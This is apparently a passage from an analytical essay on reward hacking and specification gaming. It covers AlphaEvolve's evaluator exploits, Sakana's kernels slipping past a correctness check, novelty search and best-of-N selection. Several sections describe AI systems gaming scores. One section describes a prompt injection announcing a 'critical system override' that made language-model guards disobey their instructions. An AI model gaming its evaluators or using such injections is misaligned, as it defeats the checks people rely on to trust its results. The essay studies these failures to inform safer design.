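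Even a perfect reward doesn't help if the agent plans with a faulty model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to this case and shows that even a finite set of policies no longer guarantees a non-trivial safe pair. It gets a more useful result by ignoring reversals smaller than some tolerance $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no larger reversal can occur if the agent's planning horizon is shorter than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the model's largest error in predicting the next state. The upper limit on reversals therefore grows with the square of the horizon, from about $100\delta$ for an agent that looks ten steps ahead to about $10{,}000\delta$ for one that looks a hundred steps ahead. Actual reversals may be far smaller.

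### Why patches fail

A common thought experiment borrows from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron, expecting it to use about four buckets of water. The machine's score rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets earn a higher score than four, and the machine floods the workshop. Suppose the owner foresees this and forbids the machine to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The machine stays within the limit by building small machines, which build more machines, and these flood the workshop.

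The two-variable example shows what went wrong. If the designers forbid any $a$ above 9, the optimizer goes to exactly 9, because the highest permitted score is there. The intended value at that point is 2.20, less than at the start. Forbidding any $a$ above 5 would work perfectly, but to choose 5, the designers would have to know that $b$ matters and when the exchange stops being worthwhile. If they knew that, they could have put $b$ in the specification. The 50-kilogram limit is a guess made without that knowledge. It limits what the machine itself moves, but the harm comes from water on the floor.

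This is the problem of the *nearest unblocked strategy*, which the earlier example of an AI that turns from heroin to cocaine also illustrates. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely complies. Even a simple optimizer can show this pattern. If an early chess program keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board because of a flaw in how it evaluates positions, forbidding that move leaves the flaw in place, and the program may move its queen to the left edge instead.

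Patches seem more promising than they are because people have simple words for complicated categories. "Poisonous" is one word, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely irregular. Asking for food that isn't poisonous feels like adding one condition, but a designer who has to spell it out in terms of molecules may have to add thousands.

Dharna and colleagues distinguish two kinds of repair. Designers usually have to change the reward if it is wrong, and fix the environment if the agent is exploiting a bug or a missing rule in it. The 50-kilogram limit changes the environment even though the problem is in the reward, since a flood would still score higher. Dharna and colleagues add that the distinction is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together define the task.

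Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that an evaluation will always have more gaps to patch. They apply Holmström and Milgrom's older result from economics that workers shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among $N$ aspects of quality, of which the evaluation covers only $K$. If the evaluation has any influence beyond what the agent would do anyway, the uncovered aspects get less effort than they should. A patch increases $K$ by one, and the problem moves to the aspects that remain uncovered.

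Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse, because each tool adds an aspect of quality and so do many pairs of tools. If every pair counts, ten tools give at least 55 aspects and twenty give at least 210. A team that can check five aspects per tool would cover at most 91 percent of them with ten tools and 48 percent with twenty. This count doesn't measure how much the unchecked aspects matter, though, and a single test of the final result may cover many at once. Wang and Huang's conclusion is also milder than that of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They prove that the agent does worse than an ideal one with the same resources, but it could still be far better than no agent.

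### Goals with a limit

A machine can still favor an extreme plan when its score is capped. Suppose the machine in the flooded workshop gets 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. More water no longer earns more, but the machine can't be certain of success, because someone might empty the cauldron or a sensor might be faulty. If pouring four buckets succeeds with probability 99.9 percent, and building more machines to keep refilling the cauldron succeeds with probability 99.99 percent, the second plan has the higher expected score.

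A difference of only 0.0009 determines the choice because the specification gives no weight to anything else. A penalty of 0.001 for flooding would reverse the choice, but the designers would have to think of flooding before they could include it.

*dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on Russell's observation, makes the same point about a numerical target. An AI runs a factory and should produce 15 widgets. An AI that wanted as many widgets as possible would have a reason to take over the world, but 15 takes only an efficient factory. If its score is $-(v-15)^2$, where $v$ is the number it produces, then its expected score is

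$$-\operatorname{var}(v) - (\mathbb{E}[v] - 15)^2.$$

A factory that averages exactly 15 already has the second term at zero. With a variance of 4 it scores −4, and it can score higher only by making production more regular. Up to a point, that is good management. But pushing the variance to an extreme could mean building excess capacity, controlling every supplier and removing people who might interfere, even with an ordinary target like 15.

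*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects to Russell's observation by arguing that extreme values are likely only if the optimizer knows its environment perfectly, which no real optimizer does. This is a fair point about extreme actions that might backfire and lower the optimizer's own score. But in the widget example, uncertainty makes the extreme action attractive, because the AI gains by removing that uncertainty. Whether uncertainty restrains an optimizer therefore depends on whether drastic action makes its score more or less predictable. In both cases, uncertainty gives the optimizer no reason to protect something the score omits.

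### The conditions the argument needs

The argument requires three conditions, which together make an unintended extreme likely. How much harm the extreme does depends on the shape of intended value and on how far the omitted variables can fall.

1. **A rich domain.** There must be more ways of raising the score than the designers can list, which rules out tic-tac-toe.
2. **An incomplete specification.** Something people care about must be missing from the score, or have the wrong weight in it, which rules out chess as a pure game.
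3. **At least one stage that selects hard.** If a machine chose at random among the simple plans that people would normally use to fill a cauldron, it would rarely flood anything.

The third condition is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the machine accepts any plan with at least a 99.9 percent chance of success instead of maximizing that chance. Flooding the workshop and pouring four buckets both pass this test. Another part of the program must propose the plans, and if it happens to favour plans that take up the least disk space, it may propose the flood.

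## Experiments in which one search found both discoveries and exploits

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, can meet all three conditions because it works in rich domains, selects strongly among candidates, and often uses incomplete evaluation functions. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of applying it to 67 mathematical problems. Two of the paper's four authors worked at DeepMind, which has an interest in the results, but the paper also covers problems on which the system failed or exploited a mistake in the set-up. Because the basic search procedure stayed the same across problems, the paper is a good place to look for discoveries and exploits with a common source.

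### How AlphaEvolve searches

Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but without any triangles or loops of four links. A standard program starts with a random network, adds or removes a link, keeps the change if it improves the score, and continues until no small change helps. AlphaEvolve searches in a similar way, but it changes programs instead of networks.

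1. The user writes an evaluator, which is a fixed piece of code that runs a program and gives its output a score. The user also supplies a few simple programs to start from.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better-scoring programs and passes them to a language model, along with any advice from the user.
3. The language model writes altered versions of these programs.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions.
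5. The highest-scoring versions become the basis for the next round.

The language model generates varied ideas, and the evaluator selects among them. The mathematician Terence Tao, one of the paper's authors, explains in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that this makes the model's errors fairly harmless. Most bad ideas score poorly and are dropped, while a few odd ones add enough variety to get the search out of a dead end, but a bad idea that scores well is kept.

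In most of the experiments, the evolving programs searched for a mathematical object instead of constructing it directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a search that went through millions of candidates with little compute. When the team wanted a pattern that worked at every size, they asked for a general program and scored it on many sizes at once.

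According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight. Some of the matches involved little searching because the language model recognized classical inequalities whose best case is already known and guessed the answer within a round or two.

### A smaller Kakeya set

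One of the new results concerns the finite-field Kakeya problem. The problem uses a grid of $p \times p \times p$ points, where $p$ is a prime number and the coordinates wrap around, so that $p$ counts as 0. A line starts at one point and repeats the same step until it returns to that point, passing through $p$ points. A Kakeya set contains at least one line in every direction, and the goal is to make the set as small as possible.

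For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

points. This is 53 of the 125 points when $p$ is 5, and 266,501 of about 1.03 million when $p$ is 101. Most of the set consists of the points

$$\left(x,\ \tfrac{q_1+q_2}{2} - x^2 - \tfrac{p-1}{4},\ \tfrac{q_1-q_2}{2}\right),$$

where $x$ can be any number on the grid, but $q_1$ and $q_2$ must be squares in the wrap-around arithmetic. Only $(p+1)/2$ of the $p$ numbers are squares. There are therefore $p\,((p+1)/2)^2$ such points, or roughly a quarter of the grid. Two smaller pieces in the plane $x = 0$ complete the set.

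The improvement is very small, since the best earlier bound had the same first two terms, followed by an unspecified term that grows at most in proportion to $p$. The result is still a discovery and not an exploit, because the team did not rely on the score. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, proved the formula correct, and another program, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a formal proof that a computer could check.

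AlphaEvolve's results were less clearly new in four dimensions. Tao recounts that the team thought it had a more noticeable improvement, but then found essentially the same construction in a paper by Bukh and Chao. He doesn't know whether the language model had learned from that paper in training. AlphaEvolve found new constructions for the related problem of Nikodym sets, but they were worse than choosing points at random. They still gave Tao the idea for a hybrid that outperforms both, so they were useful in a way that their score did not measure.

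Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were "already within reach of current mathematics" but that people had missed because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so long. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. Most of these discoveries are therefore more like the stream through the tenth-century house than the air conditioner, since mathematicians had not thought of them but could understand them once they saw them.

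A later project produced a result further from what its users had in mind. In October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for large values of a quantity that measures the complexity of certain networks of permutations, or ways of shuffling a deck of cards. AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two, and the group worked out that it was building enormous hypercubes, which are cubes in more than three dimensions. Nobody had asked for hypercubes or expected them, and the evaluator did not test for them, so the mathematicians had to find them by reading the code.

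### Exploits of approximate checks

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions. Many of the loopholes arose because a program often can't directly check a mathematical condition that applies to infinitely many points or requires two numbers to be exactly equal. The evaluator checks an approximation instead, such as a finite sample of points or equality within a small tolerance. A candidate that passes this check but violates the real condition can score better than any real solution.

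Tao gives an example from a problem of Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The team's first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the vertices in almost the same spot, which made their distances close enough for the evaluator to accept as equal.

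Russell's observation predicts this kind of extreme. The mathematicians cared about the spacing between vertices, but the score did not account for it, and shrinking the spacing improved the score. The paper's evaluator therefore divides the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so that crowding the vertices worsens the score. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three equidistant neighbours, as people had done before, but none with four.

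Another exploit appeared in the first problem the team attempted, which asks for a function that makes a certain integral as large as possible. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integral numerically. AlphaEvolve "always eventually" found a highly irregular function whose integral the evaluator overestimated, giving it an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues did not return to this problem, but on closely related ones they allowed only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. AlphaEvolve improved the previous bounds on all of these related problems.

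The team used a whitelist that allowed only step functions, but AlphaEvolve still found unfamiliar solutions. In one of the related problems, the best function had 50,000 steps and was too irregular to plot clearly. It raised the known lower bound from about 0.90 to 0.961, where the maximum possible is 1. As with the gravitational-wave detectors, the team had restricted the parts AlphaEvolve could use but not the overall design.

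The moving sofa problem shows how much a stricter evaluator can underrate a solution. The goal is to find the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. If an evaluator checks the shape only at selected moments, the shape can pass through the wall between checks. The team therefore counted only the parts of the shape that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. In a three-dimensional version with two turns, AlphaEvolve found a shape with a proven volume of at least 1.81, compared with estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for the two shapes already known. The team estimates the new shape's true volume at 1.84, so the strict score was less than 2 percent too low and still showed an improvement over the known shapes.

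Exact arithmetic is also slower than the usual approximate kind, and Tao writes that it takes "a non-trivial amount of human effort" to design an evaluator that can't be exploited. Outside mathematics, engineers may already have such an evaluator. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, a change that had to pass tests confirming that the circuit still worked.

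### Two scores that contradicted expectations

One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems was to find how few triangles a large network can have if it contains a given share of all possible links. Mathematicians already knew the answer, a curve that plots the smallest possible share of triangles against the share of links. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, each giving one point on or above this curve. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and gave higher scores for smaller areas underneath.

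AlphaEvolve soon achieved an area smaller than the true minimum. Each of its networks was valid, but parts of the true curve bulge upwards, and a straight line between two points can pass below the bulge. The evaluator therefore credited combinations of links and triangles that no network can have, and AlphaEvolve had placed its points where the lines cut off as much area as possible.

The team replaced the straight lines with bounds they could prove. The minimum share of triangles never falls as the share of links rises, and it rises at most three times as fast. The curve therefore lies below a horizontal line to the left of each network's point and below a line of slope 3 to the right. When the score was based on these lines, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve. The exploit disappeared even though the search could still propose the same networks as before.

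Another unexpected score revealed a mistake in the mathematicians' own reasoning. The problem concerns a polynomial whose $n$ roots add up to zero, and asks how large its critical points, where its slope is zero, can be compared with its roots. In one form, it asks for the smallest $\alpha$ that always satisfies

$$|\xi_1|^4 + \dots + |\xi_{n-1}|^4 \le \alpha\left(|z_1|^4 + \dots + |z_n|^4\right),$$

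where the $z$'s are the roots and the $\xi$'s are the critical points. The team believed that the answer was $(n-2)/n$, which is 0.6 for a polynomial with five roots. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that break the inequality for every smaller $\alpha$. For five roots, the formula suggested by its results gives only about 0.543.

When the team inspected the polynomials, they saw that the disappointing score came from a condition they had overlooked, rather than from a failed search. Their value would be needed only if all the roots were the same size, and in the most important case the roots are real numbers. Five real numbers of the same size can't add up to zero unless they are all zero, because at least three share a sign and outweigh the rest. The team proposed the lower value as a conjecture for every odd $n$ above 4, and another mathematician, Tang, later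 proved it.

In both problems, the scores differed from what the mathematicians expected, and they had to examine the solutions to find out why. The evaluator had scored the triangles incorrectly, but its polynomial scores were right and the mathematicians had been mistaken. The triangle exploit was unusually easy to notice because the true minimum was already known. On an open problem, they might have mistaken a slightly smaller area for progress.

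### An exploit that replaced a correct solution

In another experiment, which Georgiev and colleagues describe as somewhat artificial, AlphaEvolve found the intended solution to a logic puzzle and then moved on to an exploit. The puzzle has three guards in front of three doors. One always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind the first door. The prizes are $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

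Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. The strategy averaged only $83 because the cheap models made mistakes on questions of the form "If I were to ask you whether the prize is behind this door, would you say yes?" Clearer wording raised the average to $93 and then $94.

The language model in AlphaEvolve then proposed a prompt injection, which is text designed to make another language model disregard its instructions. One version asked the guard to answer as if it were the truthful one, and scored $98. Another claimed a system error and scored $103. A longer message announcing a "critical system override" made every guard tell the truth and scored the full $110.

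The evaluator gave full marks to a strategy that ignored the puzzle, and it underrated the correct strategy by $27. Forbidding prompt injections would have corrected only the first fault. AlphaEvolve would still have had an incentive to keep changing a strategy that was already perfect, and it might have ended up with another trick.

Something similar happened in a game in which AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the function. The model was told not to reveal it, but the best programs phrased their questions in ways that got the model to reveal it anyway. The team closed this loophole by allowing only "yes" or "no" answers, although the model often answered difficult questions wrongly.

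### Similar results from other systems

Researchers had noticed this combination long before they used language models to write programs. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected many cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one case from the early 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures by selecting the fastest and copying them with random changes. Some swam or walked in ways he had not designed. Others were tall, rigid towers that fell over, because a falling tower briefly moves fast. Sims got rid of these by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed.

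The collection also includes GenProg, which repairs software by evolving changes to the code until it passes a set of tests. GenProg could fix real bugs, but when the tests for a sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, it made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted.

Whether a surprising solution is an exploit can depend on what people want it for. In another case, researchers searched for different ways a six-legged robot could walk, so that it could keep walking after damage. The search found a gait in which the robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows, although the researchers had assumed that it could not walk without its feet touching the ground. This gait would be useful for a robot with broken feet but poor for one that has to carry something on its back.

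In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. Sakana claimed that its kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Outside programmers tested some of them and found problems, including one kernel about three times slower than the code it was meant to replace. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company tightened the evaluator and said it would revise its paper. Its researchers later released robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests generated kernels under more varied conditions.

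The Sakana case is good evidence of exploits but weaker evidence of discoveries, because the claimed speed-ups were measured by the same faulty evaluator. Unlike the triangle results, they could not be compared with a known optimum, and nobody caught the error until after the results were public.

### How often the exploits occurred

These cases support the claim that discoveries and exploits have a common source. AlphaEvolve produced exploits without any special procedure, and in the logic puzzle a single run produced both the intended solution and an exploit. But neither Georgiev and colleagues nor Tao reports how often exploits occurred, and the older cases are anecdotes collected because they were surprising.

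The 67 problems don't give a reliable rate of exploits. The total of 23 improvements covers results after the team repaired faulty evaluators, so it leaves out the exploits they found along the way. It is also unclear what to count, because a single run may test thousands of programs, many of which use the same loophole, and the team may have closed some loopholes before any program used them.

Even if someone counted the exploits and discoveries, the ratio between them would depend heavily on the evaluator. When AlphaEvolve could propose any function and the evaluator estimated the integral, AlphaEvolve eventually cheated every time. In the triangle problem, it exploited the first score and found the correct answer with the second. A fixed ratio could therefore hold only within one kind of evaluator, which makes the proportionality claim much weaker.

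The discoveries often seem to have needed more help than the exploits, which AlphaEvolve found without hints. Earlier researchers had placed 110 points on a 64-by-64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle, and had tried for months to place 112. AlphaEvolve placed 112 in a few days, but only after the team had told it that the best arrangements were probably almost symmetrical, with most points near the edge. On another problem, it got much closer to the best known result once the team told it what size of solution was possible.

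Mathematicians had already worked on many of these problems for decades and taken the easiest improvements, while the evaluators were new and nobody had yet searched them for mistakes. This uneven comparison is weak evidence that exploits are easier to find than real improvements. A fairer test would use one new problem and one evaluator, give AlphaEvolve several levels of freedom, and count the real improvements and the exploits at each level.

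## Whether new solutions can be found without maximizing a score

AlphaEvolve always combines wide search with hard selection, so we can't tell from its results which one causes the discoveries and which causes the exploits.

The most serious objection to the common-source claim is that novelty comes from searching widely, while edge instantiation comes from selecting hard on a flawed score. Wide search matters for novelty because a search has to reach an unfamiliar solution before anyone can use it. If the objection is right, designers could keep the wide search and give up the hard selection.

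Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 plans that its designers had never considered. Of these, 890 are worse than the existing method and score lower, 100 are real improvements, and the 10 with the highest scores are exploits. A machine that takes the top-scoring plan always gets an exploit. One that picks at random among the 110 plans that outscore the existing method gets a real improvement ten times in eleven. Both machines search equally widely, so the first one's failure isn't explained by how widely it searches. The second machine gets an average improvement instead of the best one, and it depends on improvements outnumbering exploits. With 10 improvements and 100 exploits, it would usually fail too.

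### Wanting an outcome and wanting a good rating

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, developed an argument of this kind in two essays in 2022. He criticises designs in which one part of an AI, the actor, proposes plans with the sole aim of getting a high rating from another part, the grader. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. A plan that tricks the grader into returning an enormous number would get a higher rating than any plan that makes diamonds, so the actor has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes.

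Turner illustrates this with a mother whose son is neglecting school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well. At first both versions of the boy act the same. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without noticing, she rates plans a little too highly if they involve being near him. The boy who cares about her judgment discovers this and spends slightly less time working and slightly more near the teacher. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might find that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard while tilting his head makes his mental model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to draw the scribbles, because drawing them isn't hard work.

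Turner concedes that this second boy can still make bad mistakes. He might read that brain surgery can make people more diligent and ask a friend to operate on him. He would be badly overrating that plan, but he comes across such plans only as often as they turn up among the ones he happens to consider, whereas the approval-seeking boy's search concentrates on them.

Turner's argument is about how a finished agent makes decisions. Developers could use grades in training and still end up with an agent that doesn't care about grades, but Turner doesn't show that they can reliably get this result. His argument rests on thought experiments and on the observation that people appear to compare a few plans and pick the one that seems best, without trying to find the plan that would seem best out of all possible plans.

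Some critics reply that an agent that maximizes would outcompete one that doesn't. Turner thinks the reverse is more likely, since an agent that considers every possible plan must also consider the ones most likely to mislead it, and then spend extra effort to avoid being misled. Another reply seems harder to answer. An agent can't reach a new kind of solution by copying existing behaviour. If it can't learn by trial and error either, it has to search its own model of the world, guided by a learned estimate of what is good. That estimate will contain errors, and a long enough search is likely to find them even if the agent isn't looking for them.

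### Rewarding difference instead of success

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested a search that ignores its goal. They were concerned with *deceptive* scores, which lead a search away from the goal they are supposed to measure. Their example is a woven finger trap, which tightens when its victim pulls. The victim must first push the fingers together to escape, but a search that rewarded only moving them apart would reject that step.

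Their method, *novelty search*, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from the others. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours, taken from the current candidates and an archive of earlier ones:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th most similar behaviour, and the designers decide how to measure distance.

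The main experiment evolved neural networks to control a simulated robot in a maze. It compared three versions of the same evolutionary algorithm. The ordinary version favoured networks whose robots finished close to the goal, novelty search favoured networks whose robots finished far from where other robots had finished, and the third version selected networks at random. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it.

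| What the search rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing close to the goal | 40 runs of 40 | 3 runs of 40 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 runs of 40 | 39 runs of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 runs of 40 | 4 runs of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the ordinary search needed about 56,000. Lehman and Stanley also tried a harder task, getting a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced robots that covered 4.04 metres in 15 seconds on average, compared with 2.88 metres for the ordinary search. Novelty search rewards a new way of falling over as much as a new way of walking. But once the search has tried the easy ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

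These results support the first half of the objection, that a search can find new solutions without selecting for success. They provide little evidence about the second half. The score was highest at the goal, as the designers intended, so when the ordinary search left robots stuck in dead ends, it was failing to maximize the score rather than exploiting a flaw in it.

Novelty search also maximizes a score, novelty, and this can go wrong in the same way as maximizing any other score. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that a robot could leave the maze and earn novelty by finishing at new points in the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 runs of 100 and the ordinary search in 2, which was not a significant difference. The result also depends on how the designers measure difference. When they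 treated all finishing points at the same distance from the goal as identical, novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze in only 11 runs of 40.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not select for improvements to a solution it has already found, so Lehman and Stanley suggest passing its most promising results to an ordinary optimizer. *Quality-diversity search* combines the two in one algorithm. A common version, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the highest-scoring solution it has found in each. A search of this kind found the six-legged robot's elbow-walking gait. Its cells grouped gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and the researchers had expected the cell for no contact at all to stay empty.

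Solutions compete strongly within each cell but not across cells. An exploit can therefore displace only the solutions in its own cell, and people looking through the collection may still find good ones in the others. This helps if the flaw in the score affects only a few cells. But if a physics simulator overrates the speed of any robot that twitches, whatever its gait, most of the cells could end up holding a twitching robot.

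### How hard selection comes back

The hard selection that edge instantiation requires can happen at any stage. In the example with 1,000 plans, if an early stage passes on only the ten highest-scoring plans, the final choice is always an exploit, even if the last stage picks at random as a precaution. Or suppose the designers draw 20 different plans at random from the 110 and keep the one that scores highest. They end up with an exploit about 88 percent of the time, because that is how often the 20 plans include at least one.

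Turner's argument is limited because selection can favour unintended solutions without any agent intending to exploit the measure, as when selection for speed favoured Karl Sims's falling towers. Building an agent that cares about outcomes would remove one stage of strong selection, the agent's own planning. But if developers trained a thousand such agents and kept the one whose plans a grader rated highest, they would still be selecting for the grader's mistakes.

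A diverse collection also needs a way to pick out the useful items. In the maze, a program could do this easily by checking whether a robot had finished within five units of the goal. Without that check, novelty search would have kept producing robots that finished at slightly different points, which Lehman and Stanley admit would not impress a human observer.

Most tasks have no such simple check. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) discusses *open-ended* systems, which keep producing new things without a fixed goal. Some researchers give these systems a "model of interestingness", which estimates what people would find new and worthwhile. Sheth and colleagues warn that such a model may not match what people value. The model is in effect another grader, so a search that selects hard for high ratings from it has the original problem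 again.

Their own examples show how often systems described as open-ended use a score. They mention FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system similar to AlphaEvolve, which needed about a million iterations to find a new rule for packing items into bins. FunSearch also ran every program through a fixed evaluator, so its rule, though a real discovery, was found using a score.

The problem may be weaker, though, when a person makes the choice. Someone who chooses one of 20 gaits is selecting much less strongly than an evaluator that compares millions of programs, and the person can also notice that a robot is upside down. But people can review only a limited number of candidates, so the wider the search, the more they need another way to narrow the candidates first.

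### Steering a search without a fixed goal

Giving up a fixed objective may also create new dangers. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended search may be harder to control because its designers influence the results only indirectly. Lehman co-invented novelty search, so the warning comes from someone sympathetic to the method.

They distinguish what the designers hope for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents want. In an ordinary search, the reward matches the hope fairly directly, so a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Biological evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results. Humans then acquired desires of their own, including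 a desire for sex, which birth control lets them satisfy without reproducing. Someone who had set up evolution to get intelligence would have had little control over these results.

Ecoffet and colleagues think such departures can be good. In their view, much of what people value, including justice, love and creativity, exists because humans do not single-mindedly pursue reproduction. This is a reason to doubt that designers should always want an agent to stick to the goal it was optimized for, but it doesn't give them a way to ensure that a departure will be good.

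The evidence on control is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process quite quickly. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great damage to wildlife without solving the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues say that the existing evidence is often inconclusive, including on whether designers can resolve the tension between creativity and control.

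They also warn that the search itself carries a risk. A method that rewards every new behaviour will try new ways of crashing a robot, and outside a simulator each attempt could do damage even if nobody selects the result. They propose a test in which a program must find as many new behaviours as possible without trying any that hit a wall. Someone must define the forbidden behaviours in advance, which is easy for a robot avoiding walls but, as with any blacklist, much harder in a complex domain.

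Sheth and colleagues make a stronger claim, that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. They call a system's output novel if, however much an observer has learned by time $t$, some later output will always be harder to predict:

$$\forall\, t<t'\ \ \exists\, t^*>t':\quad \mathbb{E}[L(M_t,A_{t'})]<\mathbb{E}[L(M_t,A_{t^*})]$$

$M_t$ is what the observer knows at time $t$, $A_{t'}$ and $A_{t^*}$ are later outputs, and $L$ measures the observer's error in predicting them. With a fixed reward, people can at least expect behaviour that earns a high reward. Without a fixed reward, they may learn little about next year's outputs from a safety check on today's.

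This is a good reason to keep checking such a system, but the definition covers only surprise, not harm. A program that composed ever stranger melodies could satisfy it without endangering anyone. Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their main example is OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents for its users. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, and its public library of add-on skills grew past 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. This suggests that security lagged behind growth, but it doesn't show that the two had to conflict. Ordinary software has the same problem when it grows quickly.

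### What survives of the common-source claim

The objection holds against the broadest version of the claim, because finding new solutions doesn't require maximizing a measure of success. Searching widely is separate from selecting strongly, and in the maze, a search that wasn't aimed directly at the goal found solutions that one aimed at it almost always missed.

But people want solutions that are both new and good, so they have to select by some standard. In the maze the standard was exact, so even the strongest selection on it would have been safe. When the standard has flaws, searching without the objective only delays their effect until selection. The claim therefore still holds for systems such as AlphaEvolve.

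Turner accepts something close to this for agents that choose the highest-rated of all possible plans. If designers approve only a few plans that they could have written themselves, such an agent has nothing to exploit. He thinks the danger comes from asking it for a plan that they couldn't have specified but that still does what they want. He proposes building agents that don't choose this way, but those agents would still need a way to judge unfamiliar plans. How often they went wrong would depend on how many plans they compared and how strongly they selected among them, and designers can adjust both.

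## How much error selection adds to each gain

Suppose an optimizer draws candidate solutions at random, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. When the candidates are a language model's answers, AI developers call this *best-of-N*, where N is the number of answers. The method is simple enough that we can calculate how much specification error comes with each gain in intended value. The calculations below use invented numbers for illustration, except where they come from a named work.

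### A model in which error rises in proportion

Let the score $U$ be the sum of intended value $V$ and specification error $E$. Assume that $V$ and $E$ are independent, so knowing a solution's value doesn't help predict how much the specification overrates it. Assume also that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of zero and standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$, which measure how widely they vary.

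A high score can come from high value or from high error, and whichever varies more probably accounts for more of it. Under these assumptions, each accounts on average for a share equal to its share of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\,u, \qquad \mathbb{E}[E \mid U=u] = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\,u$$

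The highest of $N$ scores is on average $\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\,M_N$, where $M_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The selected solution therefore has

$$\text{expected value} = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}}\,M_N, \qquad \text{expected error} = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}}\,M_N.$$

Both expressions depend on the number of candidates only through $M_N$, so the ratio of error to value is $\sigma_E^2/\sigma_V^2$ however hard the optimizer searches. The proportionality claim is therefore exactly true in this model. With standard deviations of 1 for value and 0.5 for error, every unit of value comes with a quarter of a unit of error.

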